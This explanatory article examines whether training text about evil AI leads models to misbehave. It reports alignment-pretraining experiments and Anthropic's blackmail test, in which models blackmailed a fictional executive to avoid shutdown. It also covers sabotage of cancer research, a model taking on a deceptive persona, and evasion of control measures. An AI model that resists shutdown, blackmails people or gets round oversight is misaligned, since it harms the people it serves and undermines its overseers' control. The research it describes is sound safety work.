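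Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour of real models closely matched what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, or models may have learned the misbehaviour from the predictions. To find out, someone would have to train models on data that differed only in its discussion of AI.

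### Changing what a model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a shorter stage. One model got ordinary text, and another got text from which the researchers had removed discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations doing the wrong thing for one model and declining to do it for the other.

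The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action might help an AI protect itself, gain resources or avoid being shut down. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's values instead of the developers'. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

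| What the model read | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(The last column is for models with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

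Good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the held-out questions and persisted through post-training. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions, so the held-out ones were similar to the others in style and subject. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Adding them throughout training raised the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent on questions the examples covered and had no effect on the held-out ones. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so 51 per cent does not show a preference for misbehaving. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, at about $35,000 each, so small differences could be luck. After post-training, the model that had read the bad examples did better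 than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

Bad examples did more damage when they came late in pretraining. The researchers gave one model a short final stage of pretraining in which half the text was bad examples. It chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time, and was still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. So concentrated bad text can do lasting harm, but novels and film reviews are spread much more thinly across the internet.

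The fall from 45 to 31 per cent when the researchers removed discussion of AI suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. It does not show that fiction is to blame, because the filter did not target only fiction. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, including documents that mentioned Skynet or HAL, any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It also flagged a report of a university discussion about military ethics.

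Tice and colleagues tested fiction as a remedy by adding friendly AI characters to public-domain novels. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gained a steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the models much less than the documents about high-stakes choices did. Most of a novel is scenery and plot, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story to a question about its own shutdown. If so, a small model may not learn much from villains in novels either, though nobody tested that.

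### Claude and the blackmail test

The best-known case involves a much larger model. In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in a fictional company where an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to shut down the AI that monitored the company's email. The AI could learn from the emails that he was having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Anthropic had designed the situation to make blackmail tempting, and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

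*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's investigation of the cause, considers three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills, or safety training might have left a gap. The researchers favour the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas the test put Claude in charge of an email account. They think Claude took the unfamiliar prompt for the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.

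Part of their evidence comes from a related test in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. This makes sense if post-training had associated good behaviour with a character called Claude, and a different name weakened that association.

A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article offered a rival explanation. He argued that real AIs misbehave for the same reason as fictional ones, because resisting a shutdown is a sensible way to pursue almost any goal. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. In one case, the reasoning was that the model had to act because being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its goal. But that reasoning applies equally well whatever the AI is called, so it cannot explain why the name mattered. Misbehaviour was still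 common under the name Claude, so both explanations may be partly right.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what the model expected of an AI. They trained experimental models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison, they added about 12,000 stories to the other documents, and blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about an AI staying calm and setting boundaries in difficult conversations. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and the researchers are unsure which features of the stories helped.

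A more obvious remedy had surprisingly little effect. The researchers trained the model on 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted temptations very like those in the tests, but misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with 85 million tokens.

A dataset of only 3 million tokens did equally well, and none of its conversations showed an AI in danger. Users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave them careful advice. The result suggests that a model can learn more from the reasons for a good decision than from many examples of good decisions.

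It also shows why a successful remedy is weak evidence about the cause. Advice to users reduced the blackmail, but nobody concludes that Claude got the idea from a shortage of such advice. Likewise, stories about good AIs could improve a model that had learned blackmail from crime novels or worked it out for itself. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but their experiments did not isolate fiction. To do that, someone could remove fiction about AI from one model's training text and non-fiction about AI from another's, then compare the two models. Tice and colleagues' filter removed both kinds of text.

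Stories about people may matter too. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters who help each other with everyday problems. In 100 of the stories, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user was rude, and never when the user was polite. The model also copied helpful characters more readily than dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like itself. By that logic, a model would copy HAL, a courteous and capable assistant, more readily than the Terminator. But the stories came in a concentrated dose at the end of training, as did the most harmful examples in *Alignment Pretraining*.

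### What the headlines said

News reports stated the cause with more certainty than the study did. Two headlines present fiction as the established cause: *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) and *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (Ars Technica, 2026). The Next Web's article was more careful than its headline, calling the explanation plausible but perhaps incomplete.

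Anthropic encouraged this reading. It wrote on X that it believed the original source of Claude's behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That claim is firmer than the study's, although "internet text" includes research papers and news as well as fiction. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming the internet at large. The accusation is fair to the post but less fair to the study, which attributes the behaviour mostly to gaps in Anthropic's own safety training that the company can fix.

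### Should people stop publishing warnings?

An essay warning that AIs could resist shutdown adds another description of that behavior to the text that future models may be trained on. Elon Musk joked about this, according to Fortune (2026), responding to Anthropic's finding with "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then adding "Maybe me too". One participant in the online discussion of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* had already expected people to use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against those who warn about AI.

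One writer's decision not to publish a story about evil AI would make almost no difference. A novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one in four million of the tokens that each of Tice and colleagues' models trained on in the main stage of pretraining. The bad examples they added at that stage were as long as some 38,000 novels, and the score on the covered questions moved by six points. A famous film adds more text to the training data than its script alone, because thousands of people retell the plot, but by then its makers can't withdraw the story.

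Companies are better placed to act, since they choose their models' training data and could filter out stories about evil AI. Transformer also describes a method in which developers label such stories as bad, so that the model learns to recognise them, even when unlabelled, and avoid imitating them. But Tice and colleagues' results favour adding good examples over removing bad ones. Removal alone reduced misaligned choices on the covered questions to 31 per cent, while good examples alone reduced them to 9 per cent. Doing both reduced them to 4 per cent, but after post-training the combination was only about two points better than good examples alone.

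The good examples also depended on the warnings. The researchers had an AI model write the test questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, and then generated documents in which AIs face the same temptations and resist them. In many of these documents, the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it. If nobody had written about the dangers, the researchers would have had less idea what a good AI should refuse to do.

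The case for restraint is stronger for material from safety tests. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because the company had published the transcripts and the model had been trained on them. Anthropic had to take extra measures to stop it. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for filtering discussions of the security measures used to control AI out of training data. A model trying to get round those measures would then have to work out how by itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. This is a reason to keep technical details away from models, not to stop writing novels about robots. Researchers can withhold those details from models and still publish their conclusions.

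### Stories as a safety measure

Anthropic's use of fiction as training data is the clearest case of stories becoming part of a company's practice, because Kutasov and colleagues explain why they thought stories mattered, what kind they generated and how the models changed. They also report applying their study's techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Because the company trained its models on these stories, the stories did not have to persuade its managers or the public of anything.

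The Next Web reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. The first of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was trained on imitations of the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on them, and it misbehaved much more often than the models that followed in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score of zero does not guarantee that it is safe in other situations. Later Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests.

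Good documents can also lose their effect quickly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about a charter for choosing the crews of trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, it followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

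Baines and colleagues based their methods on public information, so companies may use better ones. The result is mildly reassuring about evil-AI stories, because it suggests that a few clear examples in post-training can override a large amount of earlier training text. But a model's good principles could be overridden in the same way, and this would be hard to notice, because in conversation the model that now chose profit could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.
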